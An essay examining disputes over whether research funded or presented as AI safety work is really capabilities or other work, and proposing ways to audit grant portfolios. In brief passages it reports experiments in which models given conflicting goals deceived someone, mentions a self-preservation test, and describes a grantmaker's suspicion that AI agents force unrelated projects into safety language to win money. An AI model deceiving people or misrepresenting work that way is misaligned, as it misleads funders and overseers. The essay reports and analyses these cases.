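The Anthropic Fellows Program, which began as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, pays researchers to work on AI safety under the company's mentors. In August 2025, a week before an application deadline, an Anthropic researcher recommended it on a forum. A commenter replied that two papers from the previous round were not about safety and warned applicants to make sure they wouldn't end up on such a project.

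One disputed paper, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found that models sometimes do worse on a problem when they reason about it longer. It includes a test of self-preservation and a discussion of alignment, but a critic thought most of the paper had little to do with either. In its summary, Anthropic draws a broader lesson, that developers who simply let models think longer may reinforce bad patterns of reasoning.

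In the other paper, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues present a way to train a model on tasks for which nobody has supplied correct answers. They report that it is competitive with training on human labels in three areas, and that a chat assistant trained with it outperformed a similar one trained with human supervision. The critic considered this among the topics whose study would most improve AI capabilities.

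Some people had defended the second paper to the critic by saying that its method made models more truthful and harmless. The critic answered that the tests didn't measure either quality. TruthfulQA mostly rewards knowing that common misconceptions are false, as the work on capabilities correlations also suggests. Alpaca, the other test, consists almost entirely of innocent requests, such as one for a sudoku puzzle, so a model has little chance to be harmful.

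The critic was right about the tests, but this reflects worse on the paper's defenders than on Wen and colleagues. In their own summary, Wen and colleagues describe TruthfulQA as a test of common misconceptions and Alpaca as a test of helpfulness, and they call the method a way of eliciting "skills". They would be unlikely to choose those words if they were trying to pass off capabilities research as safety research.

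A better defence is that the method could help with scalable oversight. One commenter set out the argument in steps:

1. People can label easy tasks well, but reliable labels for hard tasks cost too much.
2. If developers train a model on cheap, unreliable labels, it may learn to exploit the labellers' mistakes.
3. A method that needs no labels for the hard tasks avoids those mistakes.
4. If the method also finds the most natural extension of good behaviour on easy tasks, the model will behave well on hard ones.

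The commenter admitted that the argument's weakest claims were that good behaviour is the natural extension and that the method finds it. The critic doubted both, because the method rewards answers that fit together, and a model with bad values can also give consistent answers. The critic also complained that, under the argument, any technique that uses AI to help train better AI would count as safety research.

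Later work partly supports each side. In a study from the same fellowship and another training programme, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested such methods against three realistic obstacles to using them safely and found that none reliably did well on all three. Safety researchers evidently regard the method as a possible safety technique, which supports its defenders, but it doesn't yet do the job that would most clearly make it one.

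### An acceptable rate

In the best-known reply, the defender didn't contest the critic's reading of the papers, and didn't mind if about one project in six ended up outside safety and another one in six advanced both safety and capabilities. Research often departs from its authors' plans, and a few big successes may justify many misses. A fellow who spends months on a safety question and finds something else can hardly be expected to publish nothing, and withholding the paper would also lose its safety results. The defender also estimated that the world invests about 30 times as much in AI capabilities as in safety, so a paper that strays from safety adds very little to capabilities work.

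The critic still objected to a programme with "AI safety" in its name producing such papers, because applicants might have to choose between refusing a project and doing work they thought harmful. The argument about the ratio of 30 to one does not refute that complaint. A funder can reasonably accept some misses, but people who join to work on safety should know about them beforehand.

Six projects are also too few to establish a rate. If they were a random sample of the programme's output, one miss in six would be compatible with a long-run share of misses anywhere from under 1 percent to about 64 percent. According to Anthropic, the programme has since grown to more than 200 fellows, over 65 percent of whom have published work from it. Neither of the criticised papers is among the six examples in the company's later announcement, but any company would choose its clearest cases as examples.

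### The quarrel over intent

The critic also asked whether promoting capabilities research as safety research wasn't a central example of safetywashing. The defender replied that the publicity meaning requires intent, so "accidental safetywashing" is as odd a phrase as "accidental first-degree murder". A third participant answered that most greenwashing isn't a conscious scheme, since people who do harm usually persuade themselves that they are behaving well. Outsiders would distrust a tobacco company's research on cigarette safety without proof that any scientist was lying, and on this view they should apply some of that suspicion to safety research at a company that earns billions from AI.

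A researcher who knew many of the people involved thought the comparison with tobacco scientists was unfair. The papers' supervisors had spent years in something like a movement worried about AI before they took the job, whereas tobacco scientists had no such history with cigarettes. The researcher argued that if the supervisors had misjudged what helps, honest error was the simpler explanation, and that if colleagues were knowingly disguising capabilities research, some of those who believed in safety work would have resigned and said so. The reply was that few fellows have such a history, that staff often keep quiet about much worse, and that nobody had accused them of knowingly disguising anything.

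By the end, the two sides mostly agreed that the researchers meant well, but still disagreed about whether good intentions protect researchers from a bias they can't see. Neither side can settle this from the papers, because almost any study that a company could use will look shaped by commercial incentives. To test the charge of bias, critics would have to say in advance what safety researchers without those incentives would study, then compare the two groups.

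There is little evidence here for the narrower charge of relabelling. The fellowship presents its research as safety work, while Wen and colleagues describe the same experiments mainly in terms of skills. But these descriptions come from different people, and neither replaced the other. Nothing suggests that money changed what anyone wrote. Anthropic also pays for capabilities research, so its staff didn't need a safety label to get such a project funded, although a junior researcher might have needed the fellowship to take part in it.

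### The MIT grants

A year earlier, the forum user defun (2024), in *Thoughts on this $16.7M "AI safety" grant?*, questioned three grants that Open Philanthropy had recommended for Neil Thompson's research group at MIT, which studies trends in computing and the economic effects of AI. The grants were worth $550,688 in 2020, $13,277,348 in 2022 and $2,911,324 in 2023. The user singled out two of the group's papers, one on the computing needs of deep learning and one on the cost of automating visual tasks, and called the second irrelevant to existential risk.

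Peter Slattery, who disclosed past, present and possible future ties to the group, gave the most useful reply. He wrote that the grants were for "modeling the trends and impacts of AI and computing", so the post was wrong to call them AI safety grants. Open Philanthropy had funded neither of the two papers, and much of the work it had funded was still unfinished. He thought the research was relevant to safety, but only indirectly. The critic conceded some of this and put a link to the reply at the top of the post, but pointed out that the money came from a budget for potential risks from advanced AI.

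Other readers argued about whether the research was useful. One, who had applied for an internship with the group, praised the automation paper for improving on studies that only ask people which jobs AI could do. The paper estimates what automation would cost and assumes a firm will replace a worker when the machine is cheaper. The reader thought economists, policymakers and journalists would learn more from this than expert forecasters, who would find it obvious. The benefit for safety would be indirect. For instance, governments might prepare better if they understood how far AI could shift economic power away from workers.

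Even this reader was surprised by the size of the grants, since economics research is usually cheap. The critic noted that Epoch AI, a research group that studies similar trends, had received $9.1 million from the same funder and produced work that far more people used. That comparison is a reasonable challenge to the funder's judgement, but it is much weaker evidence against Thompson's group, which can't be blamed for winning a large grant.

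The case does not meet the first condition for relabelling. All three grants were titled "AI Trends and Impacts Research", which fairly describes the group's work, and nobody produced a second description in which the group presented its economics as safety research. The critic inferred the word "safety" from the funder's budget heading. Open Philanthropy seems to have selected people who already did the work it wanted, then paid them to do more.

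The research is one of many projects, including much work in economics and law, that may help society handle AI without making any system safer. It isn't capabilities work either, since forecasting the cost of automation doesn't make a model more capable. A funder that groups such projects with technical safety research will make its safety spending look larger, even if every applicant has been candid.

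### The projection problem

A broader criticism concerns research that does make AI systems safer. An essay on what it calls the "projection problem" argues that researchers start from the danger of superintelligent AI, then study it on today's models because no others are available. They reason that since alignment is the most important problem, they should practise by aligning current systems. Soon, according to the essay, they are testing, attacking and monitoring commercial products, as any company's own safety team would. The essay accepts that this work is useful, but objects that philanthropists fund it as neglected research on existential risk when companies have to do it anyway to sell their products.

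The essay compares this with self-driving cars. Suppose charities gave grants to protect people from cars that might one day go rogue, and the grantees used the money to make today's cars brake more reliably. The cars would be safer, but people would also adopt them sooner, which would help fund the next, more powerful generation. If that generation is the real danger, the grants might bring it closer.

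The essay also criticises experiments in which researchers give a model conflicting goals and report that it deceived someone. It argues that these experiments mainly show that a model can reason through a scenario and that its training is brittle. But a company may also give a working agent conflicting goals, and a deceptive answer would then do real damage, whatever the cause. This criticism also assumes that current models are too inconsistent to pursue a plan for long, which becomes less plausible as models take on longer tasks.

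The argument about money is stronger, and Open Philanthropy acted on similar reasoning when it excluded jailbreak research about mere mistakes from its 2025 call. But a company with a commercial interest in a safe product may not look hard for dangers its customers can't see, or publish what it finds. A philanthropist who pays outsiders to run a test that the company also runs may get an independent, public result. Whether that is worth the money depends on the project, and the essay, which is presented as opinion, names hardly any projects and gives no spending figures.

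The three-part test doesn't fit this charge well, because the essay describes nearly the reverse of relabelling, in which a group's work changes but its description of that work doesn't. A group might describe its research as preparation for superintelligence in both 2022 and 2026, even though by then it spends most of its time checking whether a chatbot is fit for release. An investigator who looked only for new descriptions would miss the change. To find it, the investigator would have to compare the group's work in the two years and ask whether the old description still fits.

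### Britain's institute after its new name

The clearest cases of safety research taking on another name come from government institutes. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025, the minister promised that its work wouldn't change, but the government said in the same announcement that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. According to Fortune (2025), the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that it had concentrated on security from the start.

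Critics saw the announcement as a change of course. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted one worried expert, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology. AI Now (2025), a research institute critical of the large AI companies, objected to the partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. It argued that advanced models have security flaws, so using them in defence could put the country at risk.

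Kyle gave more detail in a letter to Parliament ten days later. He left work on bias to other programmes in his department, including a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI. He also wrote that the institute can't ignore the possibility that risks will come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. A model that causes harm without an attacker is a safety problem on most definitions, including the one that reserves "security" for deliberate attacks. Kyle was therefore promising to continue at least some safety research under the name "security", which doesn't quite fit it.

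The institute's grants support what he said. Later that year it started the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, which it would have had no reason to do if it had given up safety for crime-fighting.

Ministers, who also fund the institute, changed the description of its work. Whether the work itself changed depends on the area. Alignment research continued, so there the renaming does look like relabelling, but the team on criminal misuse was a real addition. Hogarth and the critics disagree about whether the institute had ever paid much attention to bias, and a list of its projects from 2024 would do more to settle this than either side's statements about its purpose.

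### Three names in America

In March 2025, before the US AI Safety Institute was renamed, its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sent a new version of the cooperative research agreement to the institute's partners in a consortium of outside organisations. According to Biometric Update, NIST told scientists who work with the institute to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives.

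That instruction provides two versions of one document and an obvious cause for the difference between them, but it doesn't show what happened in the partners' laboratories. A company testing models for dangerous knowledge could have deleted a word and carried on, while a team studying unfair lending may have lost its reason to take part. These agreements let government and outsiders do research together, so most partners probably risked losing a collaborator rather than their salaries. They therefore had less to fear than the health researchers whose grants came under review, and perhaps more freedom to keep their work as it was.

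The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gave it both old and new tasks. It would still test whether models help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It would also be the industry's main contact in government, compare American systems with those of adversaries, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other countries. Lutnick himself accused others of relabelling, complaining that they had long imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

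That mixture explains how observers could read the change in opposite ways. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the survival of the institute's core mission under a new name, while Carvao saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. MacKenzie's reading fits the testing, and Carvao's fits the rest of the list. A researcher who measured a model's knowledge of chemical weapons could have continued the same work as national security research, but a fairness researcher could not have relabelled their work to fit anything on the list.

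The consortium's name lost the word "safety" in May 2026. The National (2026) reported that the consortium would now concentrate on innovation and adoption, with six groups working on how to measure and evaluate AI. According to FedScoop's *A federal AI consortium reemerges with a new name*, some earlier work would continue under a different scope, and the consortium was looking for new members. New members make a change in the consortium's work harder to judge, because recruitment can change that work even if every existing member carries on as before.

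By October 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its research partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI, had lasted through all three names. Scale announced the partnership with the original institute in February 2025. The partnership's first result, described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), was DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67 percent correctly. Models usually answered even the questions they flagged as open to misuse.

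Many researchers would call this a safety evaluation, and a Scale executive described it to FedScoop as a tool for assessing risk. The executive also said the government chose chemistry when Scale asked which area of national security to start with. The project could therefore have been a security project from the start, even though it began under a safety institute, in which case the later names fitted it better than the first. A plan from early 2025 would show whether the partners originally wanted something else.

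Outsiders may soon find such comparisons harder to make. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A month later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Without publications, outsiders cannot tell whether a new name has changed the work. The American centre can easily meet the first and third conditions, but whether it meets the second will remain unclear until it publishes again.

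### Researchers who change the label themselves

Ministers decide on government renamings, so these are weak evidence of whether individual researchers hide safety work behind other words. Climate scientists such as Trent Ford have said openly that they reword their proposals, but similar first-hand accounts are scarce in AI safety. Researchers who depend on the new wording have good reason not to draw attention to it. Many also don't need to pretend, because a test for dangerous chemistry, for example, does serve national security.

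Some safety researchers have also found customers who want the same work for a different reason. The essay on the projection problem mentions organisations that test models for deception and have persuaded AI companies to pay them. A foundation may pay for such a test as research on existential risk, while a company buys it as a check on product quality. If both receive the same test and report, the first two conditions for relabelling could be met without misleading anyone. The sales pitch would still count as relabelling if the organisation had adopted it to win the company's money, and it would probably admit this.

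This suggests that safety work may be easier to rename than capabilities work, at least at present. A safety team can truthfully call a test "security" or "quality" work, which governments and customers also want. A capabilities team that calls its work "safety" has to claim that the work reduces risk, which may not be true. But even a truthful new label can change the safety work later. If the company pays for most of the tests, the organisation will probably start to design them around the products the company wants to release.

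### How far critics' cases can take the argument

The disputes above would be a poor basis for estimating how often researchers relabel their work, because critics choose cases that look bad. The person who objected to the MIT grants chose two papers from a whole group's output. A long forum critique of safety researchers who joined or founded AI companies is openly one-sided, on the grounds that the companies' staff already make their own case. That is a legitimate way to argue, but a tally of such critiques would reflect the critics' interests as much as the researchers' conduct.

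The Fellows dispute is a little better, because the critic picked two papers from a known round of about six, so the size of the pool is at least roughly known. But a critic with a different definition of safety might have picked others, and the defender's count also changed with the definition. At one point the defender counted at least four of the six projects as aimed at safety, but was willing to argue for 5.25 by giving partial credit for mixed work.

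Critics also seldom see the proposal behind a paper or grant title, so they often have only one description of the project. A capabilities team that relabelled its work skilfully would attract no complaint. Critics are most likely to catch researchers who, like Wen and colleagues, say plainly that their method improves models.

Individual cases are more useful for showing how things can go wrong and for testing definitions. The MIT dispute shows that a funder's budget heading alone can make research look relabelled. If the essay is right about any group, the projection problem is a kind of drift that a search for changed wording would miss. One confirmed case of either would show that it happens, but not that it is common.

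Grantmakers see attempts to pass off unrelated work as safety research that never reach the public. One grantmaker who funds research on corrigibility (whether an AI system lets people correct it or shut it down) treats prose that sounds machine-written as a warning sign. One possible explanation for such prose is that someone told an AI agent to get money, and the agent is forcing an unrelated project into the language of corrigibility. The grantmaker regrets that this rule hurts brilliant outsiders who don't know how to write a convincing application. In the grantmaker's experience, most applications are easy to sort, and the ones that deserve real time are those that could be either very promising or an attempt at a trick.

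## What an audit could detect

An audit would check each grant's label against the work it funded, across a whole portfolio or a random sample of its grants, unlike a collection of critics' complaints. The best examples come from foreign aid, where governments label their own projects.

### Labels on climate aid

In 1998 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, introduced codes called Rio markers, one of which donor governments use to report which aid projects serve the goals of the UN climate convention. A government whose voters care about the climate has a reason to apply this marker generously, because it costs nothing, while funding a real climate project takes money from other aid.

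Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2010), in *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?*, checked the climate markers of 21 donor countries. Their database held 636,962 aid activities from 1995 to 2008, and donors had marked 10,414 of them as relevant to climate change. The check had three steps:

1. They listed keywords for cutting emissions and for adapting to a changed climate, then searched all the project descriptions. This gave more than 30,000 possible matches for emissions and more than 50,000 for adaptation.
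2. They went through the matches by hand and threw out the vast majority, because the keyword had appeared in an unrelated context.
3. They looked again at 8,854 projects that donors had marked but that were missing from their own list, so that no project would count as miscoded just because the search had failed to find it.

Of the marked projects, 4,321 (41 percent) were clearly linked to climate change and 3,226 (31 percent) clearly were not. The descriptions of the other 2,867 had too little detail to tell, and Michaelowa and Michaelowa gave donors the benefit of the doubt. Marked projects included tobacco control, a "love movie festival" and the "monetary climate" of the Democratic Republic of Congo.

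The 31 percent figure depends on a generous definition. Officially, the marker covered only efforts to limit or absorb greenhouse gases, although the OECD's guidance confusingly mentioned adaptation too. Under the official rule, Michaelowa and Michaelowa could confirm only 2,798 marked projects, or 27 percent.

Donors also wrongly left the marker off 3,254 projects that would have met even the narrow rule, more than they marked correctly. An auditor who read only the marked projects would have found the exaggeration but not these omissions. An audit of AI safety funding would likewise need to sample grants from outside the safety budget to find safety work labeled as something else.

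A wrong marker could be an honest mistake, so Michaelowa and Michaelowa also tested whether political conditions, such as voters' concern about the environment, helped predict a marker after accounting for the project's actual content. They concluded that politics systematically influenced the coding, and that misunderstanding of the marker and careless work also affected it.

In *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised*, Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues re-evaluated all 5,200 projects that donors reported as adaptation aid for 2012. They called the data "almost entirely unreliable" and blamed the lack of independent quality control.

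Aid projects are easier to audit than research grants in one important way. The film festival's description still described the event as a film festival, which contradicted the marker. A researcher who relabels a project as AI safety also rewrites the description, so a keyword search would confirm the new label.

### Counting diseases by computer

Congress and patients' groups want to know how much the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spends on each disease, but its institutes each counted spending in their own way, which made the totals hard to compare. In 2009 the NIH switched to an automated system called Research, Condition, and Disease Categorization. Specialists define each category as a list of weighted terms. Software compares the list with a project's title, abstract and aims, and puts the project in the category if the match is close enough.

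One project can belong to several categories, so the category totals add up to more than the agency's budget. That would suit AI research, where labeling each project as either safety or capabilities would misdescribe a lot of dual-use work. The system also applies the same rule to every grant, so officials who would like a category to look bigger don't decide which grants count toward it.

But the software still relies on the applicant's words. When scientists took diversity-related terms out of their NIH abstracts in 2025, a text-based count of diversity research could have fallen even where the experiments stayed the same. A similar count of AI safety grants could rise if applicants added safety terms without changing their research. To avoid this error, auditors would have to compare the description with something else, which they could do in at least five ways.

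### Comparing one group's proposals

The most direct evidence would be two proposals from the same group, one written for a safety funder and one for a different kind of funder. University grant offices usually keep copies of both. American federal agencies ask applicants to list their other current and pending grants, which would help an auditor find the pairs.

The auditor would separate each proposal's methods from its introduction. One group of readers would see only the methods and decide whether the two proposals being compared describe the same experiments, data and measures. Another group would see only the introductions and say what each project is for. A pair with matching methods and different purposes meets two of the three conditions for relabelling. Dates help with the third, since a purpose that first appears a month after a call was probably influenced by it. Teams that applied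 to both of the first two NAIRR calls would make a good trial, because safety came first in one call and was one of thirteen themes in the other.

This test doesn't work on groups that have written only one version. Newcomers have no older proposals, and company researchers may never write any. The test would also pick up a lot of harmless tailoring, where a group truthfully stresses different benefits to different funders.

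### Hiding the purpose from the judges

An auditor can test the framing with only one version of the text by removing the funder's name, the introduction and every statement of purpose, and leaving the methods, data and planned measurements. Judges read what remains and say whether the project looks like safety work, capabilities work or both. Different judges classify the full text for comparison.

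An audit could compare how judges classify full proposals with how they classify the same proposals stripped of their stated purpose. Suppose judges call 70 percent of a funder's grants safety work when they read the full proposals, but only 45 percent when they read the stripped ones. The classification of 25 percent of the portfolio then depends on what applicants say the work is for. The auditor should run the same comparison on proposals from a competition with no theme, since the safety share will inevitably fall somewhat when judges have less information. If it falls by 20 points there too, the funder's call for safety work explains little of the drop.

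Purpose can legitimately be part of what makes work safety research, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini define the field by it. An interpretability project may look like general curiosity about neural networks until its authors explain that they want to catch a model lying. The test would work worst for theoretical proposals, because a philosophical argument about why a machine might resist correction has almost no methods section to judge. It works best for experiments with a specific design. If the coding group had built tasks in which a wrong step deletes a company's records, judges could see that without reading the introduction.

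### Following the computing time

Grants of computing time leave better records than grants of money. In its first call, the NAIRR Pilot asked applicants to estimate their processor hours and break them down by computation, with the requirements of each. It also asked about storage, datasets and software. Supercomputer centres normally log the size and length of each job, and the teams' reports and papers describe the results.

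An auditor could compare a group's compute request with its usage log and its paper. Suppose the coding group asked for 10,000 hours to run thousands of short tests of whether its agent deletes records by mistake. If the log shows that two long training runs used 9,000 hours and the paper reports a better coding agent, the group would need to explain why it departed from its request.

A difference between a project's planned and actual compute use may have a good explanation. Logs record how long a job ran but not why, and a team sometimes has to train a model before testing it. Teams also reasonably change their plans when experiments fail.

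The opposite error, passing a project that was only relabelled, is more serious. A group that relabelled an old project but described its experiments accurately would pass, because it would do what it promised. The test detects broken promises, so it detects relabelling only when the applicant also misdescribed the methods. It also can't detect how a laboratory uses the computing power that a grant frees up. A laboratory might run every promised safety test on the donated machines and use its own chips to train a more capable model.

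### Measuring what the results improved

If a project produced a technique, the auditor can try it. Ren and colleagues' capabilities correlation describes a benchmark across many models, but here the question is what one method does to one model. The auditor measures safety and general ability before and after, then subtracts the safety gain that greater ability would have brought anyway:

*extra safety = measured safety gain − (usual safety gain per point of ability × measured ability gain)*

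Suppose that among otherwise similar models, each extra point on an ability test is associated with 0.8 extra points on a safety test. If a grantee's technique raises ability by 5 points and safety by 10, greater ability would account for 4 of the 10 safety points, leaving 6 unexplained. If safety had risen by only 4 points, greater ability would account for the whole gain, and by this measure the grant would have paid for a capabilities advance.

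The 0.8 figure is the weak point because it has to come from comparisons between models that also differ in age and safety training. Grantees could also choose a safety test that makes their work look good, so the auditor should pick the tests, preferably after the grant has ended.

Much safety work, such as a new evaluation, a proof or a study of regulation, produces no technique to try and so changes no model's score. Sincere projects can also fail. Researchers who spent a year on a defence that didn't work would get the same zero as a team that never cared about defence, even though funders need people to attempt things that may not work. This test measures what the money bought, and on its own it is no evidence of whether researchers described their work honestly.

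### Following the applicants who lost

The work of losing applicants is the closest evidence of what the winners would have done without the money. Mancuso and Broström compared only the topics of applicants' papers, but an auditor of AI grants could read the papers in full and check whether the losing groups ran the experiments they had proposed.

| What a losing group does next | Most likely reading |
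|---|---|
| Runs the proposed experiments and drops the safety description | It wrote the description for the call |
| Runs the proposed experiments and keeps the description | It meant it, or other funders reward the same words |
| Never runs the experiments | It needed the grant to do the work |

The best comparison is between groups that narrowly won support and groups that narrowly missed it, since reviewers thought them about equally good. If most of the rejected groups ran the same experiments anyway without calling them safety research, many of the winners would probably have done the same had they been rejected.

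Losing groups are still an imperfect comparison. Some will win money from another safety funder and have no reason to change their wording. Others will carry out a cheaper version of the project, which an auditor could interpret either way. Applying may also change the applicants. Mancuso and Broström cite Ayoubi and colleagues' study of 775 applicants to a Swiss programme for interdisciplinary research, in which both winners and losers later published more than similar scientists who hadn't applied. The audit would also take years, because a group that loses in 2026 may not publish the work until 2028.

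### How many accusations would be right

All of these tests will make mistakes, and a test can flag more grants wrongly than correctly even if it catches most of the relabelled ones. Suppose a funder has 1,000 AI safety grants, 100 of which are relabelled, and a test catches 80 percent of the relabelled grants but wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. The test would flag 80 grants correctly and 90 wrongly.

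| | Relabelled | Not relabelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The test flags 170 grants, 80 of them (47 percent) correctly. Although the test seems quite accurate, most of its flags are wrong because grants without the problem outnumber grants with it nine to one. A funder that cancelled every flagged grant would punish more innocent groups than guilty ones.

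Yet the same flags give the right total. If *r* is the share of grants that are relabelled, the share flagged is 0.80 × *r* plus 0.10 × (1 − *r*). Solving for *r* gives:

*r = (share flagged − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = (0.17 − 0.10) ÷ 0.70 = 0.10*

The auditor can recover the true rate of 10 percent without knowing which 80 of the 170 flags are correct. This kind of audit is therefore much more reliable for estimating a rate than for accusing a particular person.

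The estimate needs a lot of grants. With 1,000 grants, the margin of error from chance alone is about 3 percentage points either way. With 100, it is about 10 points, so the auditor couldn't rule out that there was no relabelling. With 35 projects, the size of the first NAIRR round, it would be about 18 points. Few AI safety funders have made enough grants to learn much alone, so several would have to pool their records.

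Estimating the rate also requires the test's error rates, which are harder to obtain. If the auditor believes the test flags 10 percent of honest grants but it really flags 5 percent, it will flag 125 grants in total and the formula will give a rate of under 4 percent. If it really flags 15 percent, the formula will give 16 percent. A modest misjudgement about the test can make the problem look much smaller than it is, or half as big again.

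To measure an audit's error rates, auditors need proposals they already know to be either safety work or relabeled capabilities work. They could pay capabilities researchers to write up finished projects as safety proposals, then mix these with proposals from groups that have worked on safety for years. The planted proposals might be too easy to spot, though, since real applicants whose salaries depend on the grant would presumably try harder to make their work look like safety research.

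A second test helps with individual cases. If it has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, it will confirm 64 of the 80 correct flags and only 9 of the 90 wrong ones, so 88 percent of the remaining accusations will be right. But requiring both tests to flag a grant will miss 36 of the 100 relabelled grants. The independence is also doubtful, because a vague methods section could cause errors in both tests. Even at 88 percent, about one accused group in eight would be innocent, so a funder should hear the group's side before acting.

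### Who could judge

Several of these tests need people who can classify a project correctly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives some idea of how hard that would be, although it studied judgments of which of two safety proposals was better, not whether either was really about safety.

In one study, a language model wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience evaluated them. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, they agreed with colleagues' preferences only 53 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. After the discussions, agreement was 68 percent among judgements that the researcher felt strongly confident about.

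Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs in which a confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that an experienced researcher would match the label 77 percent of the time. That estimate applies to fairly clear cases, but an auditor can't discard the unclear ones, which in AI safety are likely to include most of the dual-use work.

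In 17 percent of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which discussion can fix. In 23 percent, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and in 21 percent they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Judges deciding whether better calibration reduces harm would have the same differences, and more discussion might not settle them. It would be more honest to report two rates, one for a broad definition of safety and one for a narrow one, than to force a panel to agree.

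Language models did worse. The best, Fable 5, matched the labels 60 percent of the time, narrowly better than guessing. The others scored as low as about 41 percent, and none did clearly better than guessing.

The models judged proposals partly by how well they answered a question about safety research, although the instructions told judges not to focus on that. When both proposals in a pair answered the same question, 42 percent of the models' explanations were based mainly on how well they answered it. Removing the question improved the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs. This weakness would be especially damaging in an audit, because a model that read a funder's call before judging a proposal might similarly reward the applicant for echoing the call, which is what a relabeller does. An auditor who used a model would be wise to hide the call from it, and to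 show it each pair in both orders, because swapping the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* thought neither side had a fair chance. By the commenter's arithmetic, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. Both might do better with more time. Fable 5 did improve from 48 percent at its lowest effort setting to 60 percent at its highest.

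Models are much better at research tasks with a measurable outcome. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts open-ended AI research problems that required them to design experiments and learn from the results. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the score of the best expert attempts with less than half the compute, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human run. An auditor might therefore get more from AI by having it rerun a grantee's technique and measure the two gains than by asking it whether the proposal sounds like safety work.

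### Getting hold of the proposals

All the tests except the one of what the results improved require the proposals themselves, which funders and universities normally keep confidential. Published abstracts can't replace them because they usually cover only funded proposals and leave out most of the methods.

Applicants have good reasons to want their proposals kept secret, since a rival could use the ideas and a rejection may be embarrassing. Removing names would give little protection in AI safety, because a specialist could often identify the group from its methods. The field's few dozen grantmakers also know many of the applicants, so they would make poor judges of anonymized proposals.

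An audit may still be possible if proposals must stay confidential. A university could let auditors read proposals on its premises and take away only their own classifications of them. Funders could add a clause to future calls for proposals permitting confidential research on all applications, including rejected ones. Institutions sometimes agree to share proposals with researchers, as the Swedish foundation and the American universities did.

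A funder may be less keen on an audit than its applicants, because a finding that a quarter of its safety grants had paid for ordinary capabilities work would reflect badly on the grantmakers. Someone else should probably choose the sample and decide whether to publish the results.

### Gaming, and the cost to honest groups

Applicants will adapt to any test they know about. If auditors compare proposals sent to different funders, a group can describe its work as safety research in all of them, and a language model can make old and new drafts consistent in minutes. If auditors check computing logs, the group can split a long training run into short jobs. If they measure gains in safety and capability, the group can tune its technique to the expected safety test. Auditors could counter this by choosing grants at random and picking the test afterwards, since preparing for five possible tests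 is much harder than preparing for one.

Applicants would also have less to gain from gaming an audit that estimated only a rate and never named anyone. Based on the arithmetic, such an audit can estimate a rate well, but it wouldn't deter relabelling, because deterrence depends on a real chance that the funder will catch a particular group.

Penalties would fall hardest on honest dual-use work, since it looks most like relabelled capabilities work. In the example with 1,000 grants, suppose 300 of the 900 honest grants are dual-use, and the test wrongly flags 24 percent of those but only 3 percent of the other 600. There are still 90 false flags, but 72 of them are for dual-use projects.

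In the invented figures used earlier for targeted calls, a group already working on the topic gained 15 units by applying, and one that the funder caught relabelling lost 80. With a 24 percent chance of a false accusation, an honest dual-use group's average loss from accusations would be 19 units, more than the 15 it gained, and such groups would notice that they do better not to apply. The funder would end up with fewer relabelled projects, but also with less research on calibration and interpretability, some of which it wanted.

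A funder can let applicants declare that their work is dual-use and say what they expect it to do for both safety and capability. An honest group then has little to hide, and an auditor has a specific prediction to check. The declaration could not count against applicants in the competition, because if reviewers marked down everyone who admitted to advancing capabilities, applicants would soon stop admitting it.
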